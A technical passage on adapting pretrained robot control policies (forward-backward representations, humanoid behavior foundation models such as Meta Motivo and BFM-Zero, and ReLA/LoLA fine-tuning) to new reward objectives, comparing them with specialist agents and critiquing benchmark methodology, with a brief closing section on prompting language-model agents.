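FB's average success on OGBench is almost the same from states (39.0 percent) as from images (39.9 percent). But using images instead of states raises its success from 73.0 to 96.8 percent in one maze domain and lowers it from 51.6 to 1.8 percent in another. Sparse-TD-JEPA has the best overall average but moves a single cube in only 46 percent of attempts, about half of HILP's best rate. Averages that leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results, like those of Zheng and colleagues, are less sensitive to a few unusual runs, but an agent's owner also needs to know about the bad runs.

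Percentages are misleading when the specialist used as the reference performs poorly. If a robot earns 400 on a task where the specialist earns 800, and 30 on a task where the specialist earns 20, its scores are 50 and 150 percent. These average to 100 percent, although the robot earned 400 points less than the specialist on the first task and only 10 more on the second. Touati and colleagues had this problem with the Proto data for the four-legged robot, where offline TD3 did so badly that one method's average percentage became misleadingly high.

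On the button puzzle, the measured gap can depend heavily on which specialist is the reference. Sparse-TD-JEPA scores 22.0 percent, which is 74 percent of the published FQL average of 29.6 percent but only 22 percent of FAN's score. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* lists FQL itself at 99 to 100 percent on the puzzle, perhaps with different rewards or tuning.

Tuning can also inflate zero-shot scores. Bagatella and colleagues tried four or six settings per method in each domain and reported the best. If six settings are equally good but their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best will appear about 13 points better than it is, on average. All the methods got similar treatment, so the comparison between them is still reasonable, but an owner with a new reward can't tune this way. Specialists benefit from tuning too, and *Path-Coupled Bellman Flows* marks the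 one task in each domain that was used for tuning. A fair comparison gives both sides the same tuning budget and doesn't use the final test rewards for tuning.

Finally, the test rewards may happen to suit the features. In the 2023 study, the cheetah's reward rises in proportion to its speed up to a limit, so a feature that tracks speed expresses most of it. OGBench rewards only reaching goals. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* suggests that this helps methods such as HILP, which learn distances to goals explicitly. The warehouse owner's reward penalizes a rare state, entering the pedestrian crossing, but none of the 13 tasks from 2023 has a penalty of this kind. Someone who needs such penalties has to include them in the test.

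### Dividing the gap by cause

The gap to a specialist with free interaction has four possible sources:

- *Data error:* the recordings lack states or actions that a good policy needs.
- *Representation error:* the features cannot express the reward closely enough.
- *Policy error:* the policy for a task vector z does not maximize the reward that z describes, because the network misjudges long-run visits or picks the wrong actions.
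- *Inference error:* a better z exists, but task inference does not find it.

In a simulator, the owner can separate them by training and testing a series of agents. This example uses the same returns as before. The owner first tries many task vectors and keeps the one whose policy earns the highest return, called z*.

| Agent | True return | Loss from the row above | Source of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
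| Specialist with free interaction | 850 | – | – |
| Specialist on the stored data | 600 | 250 | Data |
| Specialist on the stored data, trained for the fitted reward φ·z* | 580 | 20 | Representation |
| Zero-shot policy for z* | 550 | 30 | Policy |
| Zero-shot policy for the inferred z | 510 | 40 | Inference |

Here better task inference could recover at most 40 points, while better data might recover 250. This division is approximate because the search may miss the best z, and errors in training on stored data may also lower a specialist's performance. A negative loss in any row would indicate one of these problems.

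No published study runs this whole series, but several experiments isolate one part by changing a single component.

Zheng and colleagues trained the same methods on full RND datasets and on samples of 100,000 transitions. On the four-legged robot, FB's score fell from 671 to 176, while the score of their own method, BREEZE, fell from 725 to 474. The size of the data error therefore also depends on how well a method handles gaps in the data. The exploration algorithm used to collect the data can matter as much as the amount of data. In the 2023 study, FB averaged 690 on the four-legged robot with APS data and 222 with Proto data.

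To study the effect of the representation, Touati and colleagues kept the policy training the same and changed only the features. They also counted how many independent directions the features used. In the maze with RND data, the five methods that scored below 10 used between 15 and 38 percent of the available directions, while FB and the other four methods used all of them and scored from 532 to 759. An owner can count these directions without any reward, but the count detects only a lack of variety, and varied features can still be irrelevant.

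**Inference.** The cleanest test keeps the trained policies and changes only the method that computes z, as in the BLS experiments. Another test varies the number of scored states. According to *Sparse-TD-JEPA*, the part of the regression error that comes from having a limited sample is at most

σ² × d/N,

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the rewards, d is the number of features and N is the number of scored states. With 50 features and 10,000 states, this is 0.5 percent of the noise variance. Collecting more scored states would therefore change little. The experiments agree: as N grew from 10,000 to the full dataset, the sparse features kept a roughly constant advantage in how well the fitted reward tracked progress on the task. That advantage came from the features themselves. However, the formula does not cover the tendency of regression to neglect rare states, which Asadulaev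 and colleagues demonstrated with unevenly sampled data.

Zheng and colleagues kept BREEZE's representation networks but replaced its generative policy with a simpler one. On the four-legged robot with RND data, the score dropped from 725 to 530. Going back to the older representation networks while keeping the generative policy lowered the score by only 40 points. On the walker, the simpler policy scored slightly higher, so a more expressive policy does not always help.

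Bagatella and colleagues found a larger effect when they gave FB a deeper network for processing the current state. Its average success on OGBench rose from 19.1 to 39.0 percent. Most of that gain probably came from better predictions and policies, but F and B train together, so the features may also have improved.

The four losses can also interact. With APS data on Jaco, a simulated robot arm, BREEZE scored 132. Its score fell by 87 points without the generative policy and by 50 without the new representation networks. These drops total 137, more than the whole score, so each improvement helped more when the other was present.

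Running the full series for every objective would defeat the purpose of retargeting, since it requires training three specialists per reward. An owner could instead run it for a few widely different objectives, including one with a rare penalty. If most of the gap comes from the data, the remedy is to record more of it. If it comes from the policy or from inference, brief fine-tuning on the true reward may be enough.

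## Humanoid robots prompted with rewards, poses and motions

A humanoid falls over under almost any policy that doesn't actively keep its balance. If it explores without a reward, most of the data will be of it lying on the floor, and little in the training of a forward-backward representation (FB) favours useful movements over useless ones. Tirinzoni and colleagues addressed both problems by adding recordings of people. Their algorithm, FB-CPR, produced Meta Motivo, a *behavior foundation model*, which is a large pretrained control policy that a user can prompt with rewards, poses or motions.

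### Training FB to move like people

The recordings come from AMASS, a large motion capture collection. Tirinzoni and colleagues trained the agent on 8,902 motions, about 29 hours, and held back another 990 for testing. The recordings contain body positions and orientations but no motor commands, so the agent has to learn in a simulator which actions produce similar movements.

FB-CPR trains F and B with the usual loss while the agent practises, and adds four steps:

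1. It turns each recorded motion into a task vector by averaging B over the motion's states.
2. It trains a *discriminator*, a network that receives a state and a task vector and estimates the probability D that the pair came from the recordings rather than from the agent.
3. It gives the agent a reward of log(D/(1 − D)) in each state, and trains a value function Q to predict the discounted total of these rewards.
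4. It updates the policy towards actions with a high F(s, a, z)·z + αQ(s, a, z), where α sets the strength of the imitation.

The imitation reward is about 1.4 if D is 0.8, zero if D is 0.5 and about −1.4 if D is 0.2. Because the discriminator also receives z, a policy whose z represents walking gets little imitation reward for dancing, even if the dance is convincing. When the researchers removed z from the discriminator's input, the agent followed motions less accurately, but its reward scores hardly changed. Removing F·z from step 4 lowered both motion-following and reward scores, so FB gives the agent more than just a way to encode motions.

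The agent practises with task vectors from the recordings, from states it has already reached, and from random directions. This practice matters even when there is plenty of data. Tirinzoni and colleagues trained FB offline on all 30 million transitions that one FB-CPR agent had collected, and it performed substantially worse than FB-CPR.

Imitation also makes the policy for z maximize a mixture of the owner's reward and similarity to the recordings, so FB's optimality theorem would not apply even after perfect training. The owner can't adjust the mixture through z, because α already affected the network's weights during training.

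### Scores against specialists

The 45 test rewards cover slow and fast movements, at different heights and with different parts of the body. Each episode lasts 300 steps, or ten seconds. The researchers also chose 50 stable poses for the humanoid to reach. They trained TD3 separately for each reward and each pose, and PHC, a motion-tracking algorithm, separately for each motion.

| Test | FB-CPR, 25 million parameters | FB-CPR, 288 million parameters | Specialists |
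|---|---|---|---|
| Average return on 45 rewards | 152 | 180 | 250 (TD3) |
| Poses reached | 48% | 66% | 98% (TD3) |
| Held-out motions tracked | 83% | 84% | 94% (PHC) |

The larger model raised the average score from 61 to 72 percent of TD3's return. The comparison slightly exaggerates TD3's lead, because TD3's scores are the best of five training runs and the base model's are the mean of five. The scores also don't account for TD3's much longer total training. Every run took 30 million simulated steps, but TD3 needed 95 runs, not counting repeats, to cover the rewards and poses that a single FB-CPR run covered.

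The oracle planner's average return was 178.5, which was higher than the base model's but no higher than the larger model's. The difference in computing time grows when an objective recurs, because the base model takes 12 seconds for the first episode but only two for each later one. It would take about 34 minutes to run a thousand episodes with one reward. The planner would need at least 500 hours, since it takes half an hour or more per episode. The same kind of planner did poorly on all the tests when it used a learned model instead of an oracle.

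### What return leaves out

Tirinzoni and colleagues showed 50 people clips of TD3 and FB-CPR attempting the same tasks, and asked them whether each agent had succeeded and which one moved more naturally.

| Raters' judgement | TD3 | FB-CPR |
|---|---|---|
| Solved the reward task | 50% | 63% |
| More natural on reward tasks | 4% | 83% |
| Reached the pose | 87% | 54% |
| More natural on poses | 6% | 69% |

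TD3 earned 65 percent more return than FB-CPR on the reward tasks, but the raters thought it solved fewer of them, probably because the rewards describe only part of what people want. A reward for moving forward at a certain speed is equally high whether the humanoid walks or lurches. Training on the recordings biases FB-CPR toward walking, whereas TD3 is trained only on the reward.

When a reward formula only roughly describes what the owner wants, the lost return therefore overstates L, the lost value in the break-even formula, and L may even be negative. A pose describes what the owner wants much more completely, and on poses TD3 scored higher and the raters also judged it better. So human ratings are not a reason to dismiss every shortfall in return.

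These results also do not show that retargeting makes movement natural, because TD3 was trained without the recordings. An owner could add a similar discriminator to a specialist's training, but the study did not compare FB-CPR with such a specialist on the rewards. Natural movement may also be worth little in a warehouse, where some owners would prefer TD3 because it tended to reach poses faster.

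### From simulation to a real robot

*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) adapted FB-CPR to the Unitree G1, a real humanoid with 29 controllable joints. In simulation, the full state has 463 numbers, including the position and velocity of each body part. On the real robot, the policy gets only 64 numbers for the current state: the angles and speeds of the joints, the robot's rotation speed and the direction of gravity. BFM-Zero therefore also gives the policy a short history of measurements and actions, from which it can infer some of the missing information. F, B and the other value functions still receive the full state, because the robot doesn't need them while it moves.

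Training also varies the physics so that the policy does not depend on the exact settings of one simulator. It changes the masses of body parts by up to 5 percent, shifts the centre of mass by up to 2 centimetres, varies the friction, and adds pushes and sensor noise. An extra value function predicts penalties for straining the joints, slipping, letting body parts touch each other, and changing actions abruptly.

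Removing these penalties made little difference in simulation and sometimes improved the scores, but it caused severe instability on the real robot. Someone choosing between the two versions by simulated return could therefore have picked the unstable one.

BFM-Zero trained on 2.4 hours of human motion and about 192 million simulated steps, equivalent to 44 days of movement. Li and colleagues tested it on 24 rewards with a maximum return of 500. The errors in the next table are distances in radians across all 29 joints, so lower is better.

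| Version | Return | Tracking error | Pose error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information, fixed physics | 299 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Robot's version, randomized physics | 222 | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| Robot's version, another simulator | 207 | 1.08 | 1.10 |

Limited sensors and varied physics reduced the return by 26 percent but barely affected tracking. Li and colleagues suspect that task inference caused part of the drop. They computed z several times for the same reward, each time from a different random sample of stored states, and got different policies. A few of the policies for the standing-still reward were very poor.

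Scoring states from the human recordings gave better policies for ordinary walking, while scoring states from the agent's own practice gave better ones for turning on the spot and crouching.

None of these tests includes a policy trained for a single reward, so a return of 222 could be half of what such a policy would achieve on this robot, or nearly all of it. The version with full information isn't a suitable reference, because it uses the same method and has the same weaknesses.

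On the real G1, reward prompts were demonstrated on selected tasks, but returns were not measured. The robot walked at specified velocities, raised its wrists to specified heights, sat and crouched. Adding two rewards together made it walk backwards with its arms raised. It took several quick steps to recover from a hard push, and after someone pulled it to the ground, it stood up and went back to its target pose.

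Li and colleagues measured tracking for six motions. The average error was higher on the robot (1.14) than in the randomized simulator (0.80), partly because the real robot started from a random pose. If the errors are spread evenly over the joints, they come to about 12 degrees per joint on the robot and 9 in the simulator. The paper's figure for the difference, 0.0117 radians per joint, is too low because it divides by the number of joints. The paper defines the error as a Euclidean distance, so the divisor should be the square root of that number, which gives about 0.06 radians.

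### Searching for a better task vector

When the first task vector doesn't work well, the owner can search for a better one without changing the weights. Li and colleagues attached a 4-kilogram load to a robot's torso and prompted it to stand on one leg. With the vector B(g) for the target pose, the robot lost its balance and hit something within five seconds. They then used the cross-entropy method in a simulator to search around that vector, with a reward for keeping the right foot more than 15 centimetres off the ground. With the resulting vector, the real robot balanced for more than 15 seconds.

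Optimizing a sequence of task vectors also adapted a leap to a floor with different friction, reducing the tracking error by about 29 percent. One pose and one leap are too few to show how often such searches succeed. The searches also depend on a simulator that reproduces the change, such as the extra load.

The same kind of search showed that a model can contain good policies that task inference misses. Lengthening the task vector from 256 to 512 numbers raised the average return from 273 to 307, but lengthening it to 1,024 reduced the return to 252. These returns are higher than those in the table because the researchers scored states from human recordings. On selected tasks where the model with the longest vector had done badly, the search raised its returns to at least those of the models with 32 and 256 numbers. Longer vectors also made regression less reliable in the HILP maze experiments.

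### Controllers that only track motions

Many humanoid controllers learn a single skill, following any reference motion. Tirinzoni and colleagues tested Goal-TD3, one network trained to reach states from the recordings. It tracked 91 percent of the held-out motions, compared with 83 percent for the base FB-CPR model. Specialization can hurt performance on other tasks. A single PHC network trained on all the motions tracked as many as FB-CPR but reached only 5 percent of the poses.

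BFM-Zero had about half the tracking error of GMT, a controller trained only for tracking (1.08 against 2.24 on one set of motions), and used 200 million samples to GMT's 6.8 billion. However, the test included standing up from the ground, which GMT can't do. Li and colleagues describe the two as comparable in accuracy and BFM-Zero as clearly better at recovering from pushes and falls.

More recent trackers learn from much more data. *ReactiveBFM* (2026) reports that Zeng and colleagues' controller, ScaleBFM, was trained on over 100 million frames of motion, nearly 400 times as many as BFM-Zero was. In Zeng and colleagues' own benchmark, a version of ScaleBFM with only 3 million parameters tracked motions more accurately than SONIC and the other controllers they tested.

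A tracker takes a motion as its goal, so another system has to find a motion that achieves the objective. *ReactiveBFM* uses a motion planner for this, and *OMG* (2026) generates reference motions from language, audio or human movement. A person can look at the reference before the robot follows it, which is harder with a task vector. But a tracker can't take a reward as input, so if the owner wants to save energy, the motion generator has to select movements that use less of it.

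### Adding places, objects and terrain

Meta Motivo and BFM-Zero represent the body relative to its own position and facing direction. A reward can therefore specify a crouch or a forward speed, but not standing beside bay 14 or moving a box. Neither model's state includes battery charge or noise, so the warehouse owner could penalize battery use or noise only through a substitute such as joint speed. Tirinzoni and colleagues also report difficulties with movements far from the recordings, especially on the ground. Jajoo and colleagues report FB-CPR returns below 25 for four of eight crawling rewards, compared with an average of 152 over all 45 rewards.

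Several projects from late 2026 extend the state. In *S-BFM*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) add position and heading, so a user can specify a pose, a place and an arrival time. They freeze the FB policy and train a second network that chooses a new task vector at every step, based on the goal and the time left. In simulation, S-BFM reached 74.6 percent of fixed goals but held the goal for five seconds in only 35.2 percent of trials. BeJEPA, an earlier model that also includes position, reached 43.5 percent of the goals.

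Their tests also show how much trackers depend on a complete reference. When the controllers received only occasional target poses, the robot's joints were on average 159 centimetres from the correct positions with SONIC and 38 with S-BFM. SONIC normally receives the motion between poses, but here the researchers filled the gaps by repeating the target, so the result is weak evidence of its accuracy in ordinary use. S-BFM's gain comes from further training on goals of this form, so it doesn't extend to arbitrary rewards.

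In *I-BFM*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) add the position and velocity of a box and its contact with the robot's hands. They compare their model with OmniContact, a controller that plans reference motions for handling objects. The table gives success rates in simulation, where a trial counted as a success if the box ended up within 20 centimetres of its target.

| Task | I-BFM | OmniContact |
|---|---|---|
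| Carrying | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Carrying, after the robot falls | 89.3% | 1.3% |
| Pushing | 75.0% | 42.0% |
| Kicking | 70.0% | 1.3% |

I-BFM has a large advantage over OmniContact after a fall because its policy keeps pursuing the same reward from wherever the robot is, while OmniContact has to find a new plan that starts from the floor. I-BFM also worked on a real G1 with a light box, in a room with motion-capture cameras.

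These tasks resembled the agent's training recordings, which included carrying, pushing and kicking, though not carrying a box to a different height. A single z can't express the order of events, so Han and colleagues wrote a separate reward for each phase, such as approaching, lifting and lowering, and a program switched between the task vectors according to distance, contact and progress. Someone has to design this setup for each new task.

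*P-BFM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a depth camera so that the robot can handle stairs, slopes and obstacles. The policy and F receive information about the terrain, but B receives only the state of the body. A reward for walking forward therefore gives the same z on every surface, and the policy adjusts the steps to the terrain. For the same reason, no reward can refer to the terrain, so an owner could not use one to keep the robot off the stairs.

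Wang and colleagues found that task vectors preserved the style of a movement better than its progress, and the robot sometimes stepped in place when it faced an obstacle. They solved this by giving the policy two more inputs, a target heading and a target velocity. Without the heading input, the average heading error on unfamiliar motions rose from 6.7 to 14.6 degrees, and without the velocity input, the speed error rose from 0.21 to 0.32 metres per second. A person can read and edit both inputs directly, which is not true of z. Training took about ten hours on eight data-centre GPUs, but as with BFM-Zero, the study included no specialist trained for each reward.

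### Robots instructed in language

For handling objects, the main alternatives are *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's most capable model of this kind in November 2026. Li and colleagues explain that such models usually learn from human demonstrations that include the robot's actions. Large collections of these demonstrations exist for robot arms but not for whole humanoid bodies, so BFM-Zero learns through practice in simulation instead.

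Google DeepMind tested the new model on more than 200 real tasks, and 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives results for three of them. The success rate rose from 0 to 93 percent for closing a toolbox, from 29 to 75 percent for taking down a hanging mug, and from 0 to 52 percent for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. Meta Motivo and BFM-Zero can't attempt any of these tasks, because their states don't include the objects.

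In a pilot on Mercedes-Benz production lines, the humanoid Apollo 2 picked metal brackets from bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed. One Gemini model tracked the work while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. In *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, 宋 (2026) reports a 96 percent success rate, but Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials or the speed of the line.

An instruction can specify which bracket such a robot should pick up, but this factory success rate also depended on updating the model after its general training. The head of Apptronik, which makes the robot, said that a few weeks of further training had improved the model's performance considerably.

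No published test compares language-instructed robots with FB models on the same tasks. For sorting parts in a warehouse, the evidence favors a language-instructed robot, provided that the budget allows for further training. The FB models have better evidence for balance, recovery from falls and changes of posture or speed. They also accept numerical trade-offs, such as a penalty on each unit of joint speed, which are hard to state precisely in words.

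## Closing the gap with brief fine-tuning

If the robot can practise with the real reward, its owner can improve on the zero-shot policy. In the earlier breakdown of the gap, a better task vector could recover at most 40 of the 340 missing points. To recover more, the owner has to change the weights, which can make the agent worse at its next objective.

### What each kind of adaptation changes

Searching over z changes none of the weights, so the owner stores a few hundred numbers for each objective and can return to an old objective at any time. Li and colleagues used such a search to make a humanoid carrying a load balance on one leg.

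A small extra network also leaves the original agent intact. If it only corrects the value estimates that guide the search, the owner can discard it afterwards. It can also correct the actions themselves, but then the owner has to keep one network for each objective. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (Dong, Polonsky and colleagues, 2026) uses an algorithm of this type called EXPO, in which a small "edit" policy shifts the actions of a larger policy by a limited amount.

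Updating the whole policy is task-specific training from a better starting point. The updates optimize only for the current reward, so they can degrade the policies for other task vectors. It is therefore safer to fine-tune a copy. For a model with 25 million parameters, a copy takes about 100 megabytes of storage, while a task vector of 256 numbers takes one kilobyte. Fine-tuning also puts part of the objective into the copy's weights, so changing z may no longer change its behaviour as intended.

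### Correcting the value estimate with ReLA

Sikchi and colleagues developed two methods that search over z with the pretrained weights frozen. *Residual Latent Adaptation*, or ReLA, starts from the vector z_r that regression gives. The true value of a policy π_z splits into two parts:

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a, z)·z_r + (value of the reward that the features missed).

The pretrained model already estimates the first part. ReLA trains a small network R(s, a) to supply the rest, repeating three steps:

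1. The robot acts with π_z plus some random noise, and stores each transition with its true reward.
2. Training adjusts R so that ψ(s, a, z_r)·z_r + R(s, a) satisfies the usual recursion for the true reward.
3. The algorithm moves z in the direction that raises this corrected value for the actions π_z would choose.

At the junction in the noise example, the robot computed values of 7 for going left and 6 for going right, but the true values were −1 and 5. R could learn corrections of −8 and −1. It doesn't need a noise feature to do this if the state includes the robot's position. But the correction helps only if a policy in the existing family takes the quiet route.

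In step 2, the first part stays fixed at z_r while z moves. R therefore also has to account for the change in policy, which gets harder the further z moves from z_r.

### Comparing short runs with LoLA

*Lookahead Latent Adaptation*, or LoLA, trains no value network. It keeps a bell-shaped distribution over task vectors, centred at first on z_r, and improves the centre as follows:

1. It resets the simulator to a start state, which may be one that the robot reached in an earlier run.
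2. It draws five task vectors from the distribution.
3. From that same state, it follows each policy for a fixed number of steps (50, 100 or 250) and adds up the discounted true rewards. It then adds the pretrained model's estimate of everything that comes later.
4. From each score, it subtracts the average of the other four.
5. It moves the centre towards vectors with positive differences and away from those with negative ones.

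If the scores are 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the differences between each score and the average of the other four are −2.5, −1.25, 0, 1.25 and 2.5. Starting all five runs in the same state keeps any vector from scoring higher because of an easier start, but it mostly limits the method to simulators. A warehouse owner can put a robot back at the charging station, but can't easily restore its exact speed, load and position in the middle of a turn.

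The pretrained estimate in step 3 matters little over long runs. With the discount of 0.98 that Sikchi and colleagues used, its weight falls to 13 percent after 100 steps and 0.6 percent after 250. Removing it made a marginal difference in their tests.

LoLA also needs much less computation than ReLA. It processed about 2,200 interaction steps per second, compared with 14 for ReLA. At those speeds, 300 episodes of 1,000 steps take just over two minutes with LoLA and about six hours with ReLA.

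### The original results

Sikchi and colleagues tested both methods on 64 tasks in five domains: 45 humanoid rewards and 19 tasks with a walker, a cheetah, a four-legged robot and a point moving through a maze. Three of the four pretrained models they adapted (FB, HILP and proto successor measures) were trained on stored data, and the fourth, FB-CPR, was trained by interacting with a simulator. Each run lasted 300 episodes, with five random seeds.

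With fine-tuning, LoLA's return rose by 10 to 30 percent on the smaller bodies and by 40 to 50 percent on the humanoid. Much of the gain came in the first 20 episodes, when return rose by about 10 percent on the smaller bodies and 40 percent on the humanoid. For the humanoid, 20 episodes are only 200 seconds of movement.

These gains are relative to the zero-shot policy, so they don't directly show how close the fine-tuned policy comes to a specialist. A 40 percent gain on every task would raise the first FB-CPR model from 61 percent of TD3's return to about 85 percent. This estimate is rough, because percentage gains averaged over tasks can differ from the gain in average return. Sikchi and colleagues also chose each method's settings using its results on the test tasks, which may have inflated the gains.

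A further experiment supports the researchers' explanation that the pretrained families contain better policies than regression finds. They searched over z for three million steps from a random starting point, using either the true reward or the fitted one. Searching with the true reward consistently gave better policies. Practising online with the fitted reward could make the policy worse, probably because the fitted reward was unreliable in states outside the training data. ReLA, which started from z_r, found better policies in 200 episodes than the random start did in three million steps.

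### The early drop

Ordinary fine-tuning often makes an agent worse before improving it. The usual method copies the zero-shot policy and trains a new *critic*, the network that estimates the Q-values used to update the policy. The critic's first estimates are close to random. If the policy follows them, it loses its original behaviour and enters unfamiliar states, where the estimates are no better.

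When Sikchi and colleagues fine-tuned whole policies with TD3, return fell much further than with ReLA or LoLA, which search over z. On the humanoid, every version that updated the whole policy lost its skills within a few steps and didn't recover quickly. ReLA also trains a critic, and its return dropped at first too, most severely in the point maze, but it improved steadily on the humanoid. LoLA was the only method whose return didn't drop in any domain.

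The critic needs data before it starts changing the policy. *Efficient Online RL Fine Tuning with Offline Pre-trained Policy Only* (2025) tested a pretrained policy with a random critic. With no steps collected in advance, the agent performed poorly and failed completely on hard tasks. Collecting 5,000 steps first helped, but this was too few for the best results, and harder tasks needed more. Sikchi and colleagues also tried a warm-up of 5,000 steps, which is only about 17 humanoid episodes.

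Dong and colleagues found that pretraining the critic gave little or no benefit on six robot-arm tasks and sometimes slowed learning. A pretrained critic estimates the value of the old policy, while fine-tuning requires the value of the improved one. These values differed even when the old policy succeeded almost every time. Their randomly initialized critic may have done well partly because it could learn, from the first update, from stored transitions with rewards. An owner who can score old logs under the new reward could provide the same kind of data.

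Dong and colleagues trained several policies on the same data, ran all of them, and gave the critic the combined experience. The variety helped, and fine-tuning performed 26 percent better on average than it did with an ordinary pretrained critic. Someone with a policy family might get similar variety by running a few neighbouring task vectors, although Dong and colleagues tested only policies that imitate recorded actions.

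### Later tests of ReLA and LoLA

In October 2026, Tu and colleagues tested both methods on nine groups of OGBench tasks, with 20 practice episodes per task. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* gives these average success rates:

| Features | No adaptation | ReLA | LoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | 13.0% | 10.2% | 12.8% |
| ICVF | 25.8% | 18.3% | 22.9% |
| HILP | 31.1% | 23.7% | 29.1% |
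| FB | 40.8% | 38.8% | 41.6% |
| TD-JEPA | 32.6% | 12.8% | 32.0% |
| Average | 28.7% | 20.8% | 27.7% |

Practice therefore made agents worse on average. Most of the decline with ReLA occurred in the mazes. In one large maze, ReLA reduced TD-JEPA's success from 50.7 percent to zero. However, it raised FB's success on the button puzzle from 5.7 to 15.3 percent. BLS, which improves z without any practice, averaged 35.1 percent.

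OGBench's rewards are sparse, unlike those of most of the original tasks. A walker's return changes slightly with its gait, so five short runs nearly always have different scores. But a policy that reaches its goal in 5 percent of runs has a 77 percent chance of failing all five. The scores then differ only in the pretrained model's estimate of later rewards, which relies on the same fitted reward as the original z, so LoLA learns nothing new about the task from comparing them. ReLA has a similar problem, because its correcting network gets few rewards to learn from.

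The number of episodes also differs, at 20 instead of 300. LoLA's original settings use ten runs of 100 steps per update, so 20 maze episodes of 1,000 steps each allow 20 updates. Single-cube episodes last at most 200 steps, so 20 of them allow at most four updates.

A short budget can't be the whole explanation, though, because Asadulaev and colleagues gave both LoLA and ReLA 300 episodes and still found no average gain on OGBench. FB succeeded in 45 percent of attempts without adaptation, 42 percent with LoLA and 39 percent with ReLA. On 16 ExORL tasks, most of which reward the agent at every step, LoLA raised the average return from 592.5 to 616.9 and ReLA lowered it to 585.8. ReLA's average combines a 28 percent gain on the four-legged robot with a 17 percent loss on the walker.

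The dense-reward gain of 4 percent is well below the 10 to 30 percent that Sikchi and colleagues reported for similar bodies. Pretraining or tuning may account for the difference. Each team also had more reason to tune its own methods, since the original paper proposes ReLA and LoLA and both later papers propose competing methods. The evidence consistently indicates that LoLA does less harm than ReLA. It also suggests that an owner whose reward is sparse should improve the regression before having the robot practice. If nobody can score stored states, the robot has to infer the reward by acting, which Bagot and colleagues treat as a separate problem.

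### Updating the whole policy

Several studies found that fine-tuning all the weights eventually works well, despite the early drop. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* compares TD3 starting from a zero-shot policy with TD3 starting from random weights. Both trained for a million steps on two tasks: making a four-legged robot jump, and using a robot arm to open a drawer and a window. Starting from the one-step FB policy made learning 2.25 times as efficient, and both finished at about the same level. At that rate, if a specialist trained from scratch needs 1,000 episodes, fine-tuning needs about 440.

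The paper reports no early drop, but it measured performance only every 100,000 steps. On the four-legged robot, that is 100 episodes, so the agent could have fallen over in dozens of episodes and recovered before the next measurement. The result therefore doesn't contradict the collapse that Sikchi and colleagues saw within a few steps.

The comparison also leaves out the pretraining data, which was five million transitions for the four-legged robot. If each specialist needs a million steps, fine-tuning saves about 560,000 per task, so it takes nine tasks to save as many steps as pretraining used. Pretraining on existing logs avoids this extra data collection.

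Bagatella and colleagues fine-tuned TD-JEPA and FB from camera images, using the task in each domain where the zero-shot policy was furthest behind an agent trained online. Fine-tuning was again much faster than training from scratch and reached TD3's final performance. The network that processes the images could often stay frozen, so several objectives could share it and each would need only a smaller policy of its own.

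Pretraining without a reward can work as well as pretraining with one, even when the task is known in advance. *Unsupervised-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) fine-tuned one pretrained family of skills for many tasks. This approach matched or beat leading methods that pretrain on stored data with the task's own rewards. The paper suggests that learning many skills produces better features than learning one task.

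Other kinds of pretraining may not help. In *Vision Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), image encoders pretrained by imitation or on general images did no better on average than untrained ones when EXPO was used for fine-tuning. With PPO on another set of robot-arm tasks, imitation pretraining raised success from 86.4 to 94.0 percent. Encoders pretrained to predict returns from stored data helped with both algorithms. An owner should therefore compare fine-tuning with training from scratch at least once on the actual robot or its simulator.

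### When to train afresh

Published results don't support one number of episodes after which adaptation should stop. They do support an order of trials, with a limit on each:

1. Improve z without practice, for example with BLS.
2. If the reward varies from step to step and a simulator is available, run LoLA for about 20 episodes. Then test the old and new vectors on 50 fresh episodes each. If returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 100, a gain of less than 40 could easily be chance. Continue only while each further batch brings a clear gain.
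3. Estimate what the remaining gap will cost over the life of the objective. If it is less than the cost of more training, stop here. Suppose the gap is worth €300 a day and training costs €6,000. Training pays if the objective will last more than 20 days.
4. Otherwise, fine-tune a copy of the whole policy, preferably in simulation. Let the critic learn from scored logs or warm-up runs before it changes the policy, and keep the old policy in service until the new one beats it.
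5. Allow the copy about half as many episodes as a specialist normally needs. With the 2.25-fold advantage, it should have caught up by then. If it is still well behind and has stopped improving, train a new network from random weights.

The limit in step 5 is based on only two tasks, so specialists the owner has already trained are a better guide. The new network can also learn from the transitions the copy collected.

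The owner should skip these steps and train a new network if the input lacks something the policy must react to, such as the angle of a door.

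## Prompting or fine-tuning language-model agents for a new objective

A *language model* is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. With access to tools such as a database or a mailbox, it can work as an agent. Its objective usually comes in a *prompt*, which is text it receives along with the task.

Suppose the warehouse owner uses such an agent to route customers' messages and prompts it to send each one to the team that can reply soonest. If the owner later cares more about solving problems at the first contact, they can edit the prompt in a minute without changing the model's weights. They could instead have software search for a better prompt, or fine-tune the model.

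### What a prompt changes

The agent draws its response y from a probability distribution,

y ~ π_θ(y | x, p),

where x is the customer's message, p is the prompt and θ stands for the weights. Retargeting changes p, and fine-tuning changes θ.

Unlike a reward function, this formula does not score outcomes. If the prompt asks for urgent messages to go first, the model interprets "urgent" from the wording and from patterns it learned in training. The robot's owner could compute the fitted reward for any stored state and compare it with the intended reward. A prompted agent has no fitted reward to compute, so its owner has to collect messages, decide where each should go, and count how often the agent's choice matches.

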